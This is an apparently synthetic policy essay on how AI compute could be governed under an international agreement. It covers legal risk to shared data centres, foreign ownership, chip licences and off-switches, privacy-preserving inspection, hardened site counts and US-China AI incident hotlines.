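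Lawyers disagree most about shared buildings. If an army uses 5 percent of a data centre's servers and hospitals and banks use the rest, the whole building can become a target under the dominant view, according to a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept (2026). The United States and Israel also hold that an attacker weighing harm against military gain need not count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the Red Cross holds that it must. On either view, the attacker has to consider patients who would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its records.

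Concentration weakens the legal protection. If an army keeps copies of its data at many sites, destroying one brings little military advantage, so the harm to civilians is more likely to count as excessive. An attacker would gain far more by destroying the only site with enough advanced chips for an important military task, and could more easily justify the harm to civilians.

Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military and civilian computing apart, which the law already requires where feasible. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and Just Security says this kept a North Korean attack in 2017 from affecting civilian services. Amazon builds self-contained data centres for the American military. Israel, however, has argued that state-owned data centres alone could not give it the computing power that big commercial cloud companies offer.

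Separating military from civilian computing also helps inspectors, who could go through a civilian data centre without seeing military secrets. The state could negotiate special procedures for the few buildings that remained closed. But those buildings would be the most likely place to hide a forbidden run, and an enemy would know exactly which ones mattered to the armed forces. Civilian data centres are also safer away from military bases, because bombs that miss a runway can hit a data centre beside the airfield.

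### Foreign owners, inspectors and hosts

A government might hesitate to bomb a building with foreigners inside. Past attacks suggest that this depends on who the foreigners are.

International inspectors have done little to deter attacks. UNSCOM's inspectors left Baghdad hours before the bombing of December 1998. IAEA inspectors were in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025. The agency keeps teams at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, yet NDTV reports that attacks there continue. No army would retaliate for harm to inspectors, and they can leave before an attack. Their departure may be a useful warning of an attack, but it could also alarm a government that was not planning to fight.

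Citizens of a powerful state may offer more protection. In June 2025, when Russian engineers were working at Iran's Bushehr power station, President Putin said Israel had agreed to ensure their safety. Israel did not bomb the reactor, though it also had good reason to avoid a radiation disaster. French technicians gave Osirak much less protection. Israel attacked on a Sunday, when it expected them to be away, but still killed one.

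American ownership probably attracted attacks on sites in the Gulf. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran wanted to hurt its enemies and America's allies in the region. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had little more to fear from damaging an American company's property. Foreign ownership protects a site from states that want to stay at peace with the owner's country, but it makes the site a target for states already fighting that country.

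Shared ownership by the rivals themselves should work better. In the earlier example, North would lose 40 from retaliation if it bombed South's data centres near towns, and would attack if it was more than 45 percent sure that South was cheating. If North also owned chips worth 20 in those buildings, it would need to be 68 percent sure. North's engineers would also see much of what went on there, which would help verification, but they might steal designs. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them at Kahuta.

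Rivals could also put their data centres in a third country. Neither could then expel the inspectors, and the host could cut the power if either cheated. But the host could also cut off the owners for its own reasons. In the 1970s, Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent share of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. It received no enriched uranium from the plant after the 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials still cite this as a reason to enrich at home.

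The host also takes a risk. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that if armed forces depend on computing in neutral countries, an enemy may feel compelled to attack those countries, widening the war. Both rivals would have to trust the host, and the host would need strong defences or a powerful ally. Poland had such protection when it hosted Ukraine's MiroHost, but Russia would hardly have trusted Poland with Russian compute.

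### Off-switches and chip licences

An agreement could provide a less crude way to stop computers than bombing by requiring chips that work only with a current licence. The licence would be a short digital message, signed with a secret key, that allowed the chip to run until a certain date. If the keyholder did not send a new one by then, the chip would stop or slow down.

One arrangement is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a design that could control which other chips an AI chip may communicate with, and an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

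The licence would give inspectors regular leverage. If a state expelled them or refused to explain a suspicious job, its licences would run out. This would kill nobody, and the owner could resume work once the dispute was over. A rival with this option would have less reason to bomb the site.

The licences would be poor at preventing small violations. Colossus 2 could complete a banned run in minutes, so even a one-day licence would not prevent one. But licences can limit how long a state keeps cheating after its rivals notice.

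Deciding who controls the off switch is harder than building the chips. If both governments have to agree before a chip is switched off, a government that is cheating will refuse. If either can act alone, each has to fear that in a crisis the other will switch off the chips its hospitals, banks and military planners depend on. A panel of neutral countries could decide by majority, but both governments would have to trust its members not to give in to pressure.

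The fear of being switched off could recreate the problem Schelling described. Suppose North's licences run until the end of the month and South's run out on the 15th. If North refuses to renew South's, South can refuse in return, but North's chips will keep working for another two weeks. That gives North a first-strike advantage, and South might attack before the 15th to avoid it. If all the licences expired at the same moment, neither side would have this advantage.

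Longer licences would reduce the fear but give a cheat more time. A better compromise might be to let chips with expired licences keep running trained models but cut their fast connections to other chips. Refusing a licence would then stop most large training runs but leave hospitals and banks with the AI systems they already used. Some training might still continue, since DiLoCo has shown that models can be trained over slow links.

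An off-switch is also easier to use wrongly, because the side using it loses so little. If switching off South's chips for two weeks meant a loss of only 2 for North, and worked as well as an attack, North would do it on a suspicion of barely more than 2 percent, and South would suffer many needless shutdowns. If North also had to pay 10 in compensation for each false alarm, it would wait until it was about 12 percent sure.

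Hackers could also steal the keys, then issue false licences or threaten to withhold real ones. If they could make the enclosures detect tampering that had not happened, they might destroy all of a country's chips at once. A state that physically holds the chips may find a way around the lock. Rivals would therefore still want inspectors and would probably keep the option of a missile strike.

### Inspection that reveals less

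Inspectors need to know whether a state is complying, but not necessarily where its most important jobs run or which cooling pump serves which hall. Several methods could let them check compliance without learning those details.

A chip could prove roughly where it is without giving its address. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 km of the server. Each chip would sign its reply with its own secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider that key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

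Re-running parts of a declared training job also need not expose the developer's secrets. The two sides could build a small data centre that both had checked, seal it, and allow it to report only whether the results matched. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a similar system for plutonium from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use. Its instruments were meant to measure a sealed container and show a green light if the contents matched the declaration, without revealing anything about the weapon design.

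These methods would help most with small and medium-sized clusters, whose locations an enemy may not know, but they would not hide Colossus 2. They would also take time to become available. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors in the buildings and reduce their visits as better chips became available. States would therefore have to reveal the most in the first years, when trust between them was lowest.

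### A middle number of hardened sites

Some number of data centres between five giant ones and thousands of small ones may be few enough for inspectors to cover and too many for an attacker to destroy easily. The table extends the earlier example, in which each attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying an ordinary site and a 40 percent chance of destroying a hardened one. The last column divides America's compute equally among the sites, assuming the country has 75 percent of a world total of 45 million H100-equivalents.

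| Number of sites | Ordinary sites: share surviving 10 attacks | Hardened sites: share surviving 10 attacks | Hardened sites: share surviving 100 attacks | H100-equivalents per American site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 1% | 3.4 million |
| 25 | 68% | 84% | 13% | 1.4 million |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 36% | 680,000 |
| 100 | 92% | 96% | 60% | 340,000 |

Twenty-five hardened sites would withstand ten attacks as well as 50 ordinary ones, so hardening could halve the number of places that need a permanent inspection team. But the best number of sites depends heavily on how many attacks a country fears. A hundred attacks would destroy most of the compute at 25 hardened sites, so a country that feared that many would want at least 100 sites.

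The last column suggests that a very small number of sites is unrealistic for the United States. With 25 sites, the average one would be nearly as large as Colossus 2. With 100, the average would be less than a quarter the size of Colossus 2, but still far too large to hide. A hundred permanent inspection teams would be expensive for an inspectorate but would cost little compared with the chips they watched. China has less compute and could fit it into fewer sites, but an attacker could then destroy a larger share of it with the same number of missiles. An equal limit on the number of sites would therefore expose China more, and negotiators might do better to limit the compute at each site.

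### Incident channels

Some attacks begin with a misunderstanding, which a telephone call might clear up. For instance, a burst of unusual activity at a data centre may look like a government's doing but come from a faulty AI system.

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan the next day. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a notification system a week earlier, amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, malfunctioning autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

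According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, the United States and China announced their hotline without saying what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Those details matter, as does each side's willingness to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

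A communication channel adds little to verification by itself, because a cheating state can lie over it. Its messages would be more useful if inspectors could check them. For example, if China reported a fire at a data centre, resident inspectors could confirm it within hours, perhaps before the United States decided that the outage was cover for moving chips.

The channel could do more to prevent an attack made in error. India and Pakistan agreed in 1990 to restore a hotline between their military operations chiefs, and on 10 May 2025 contact between the two armies led to the ceasefire. But that contact did not settle what had happened at Kirana Hills. India publicly denied hitting the site, and a retired general said fifteen months later that one of its drones probably had.
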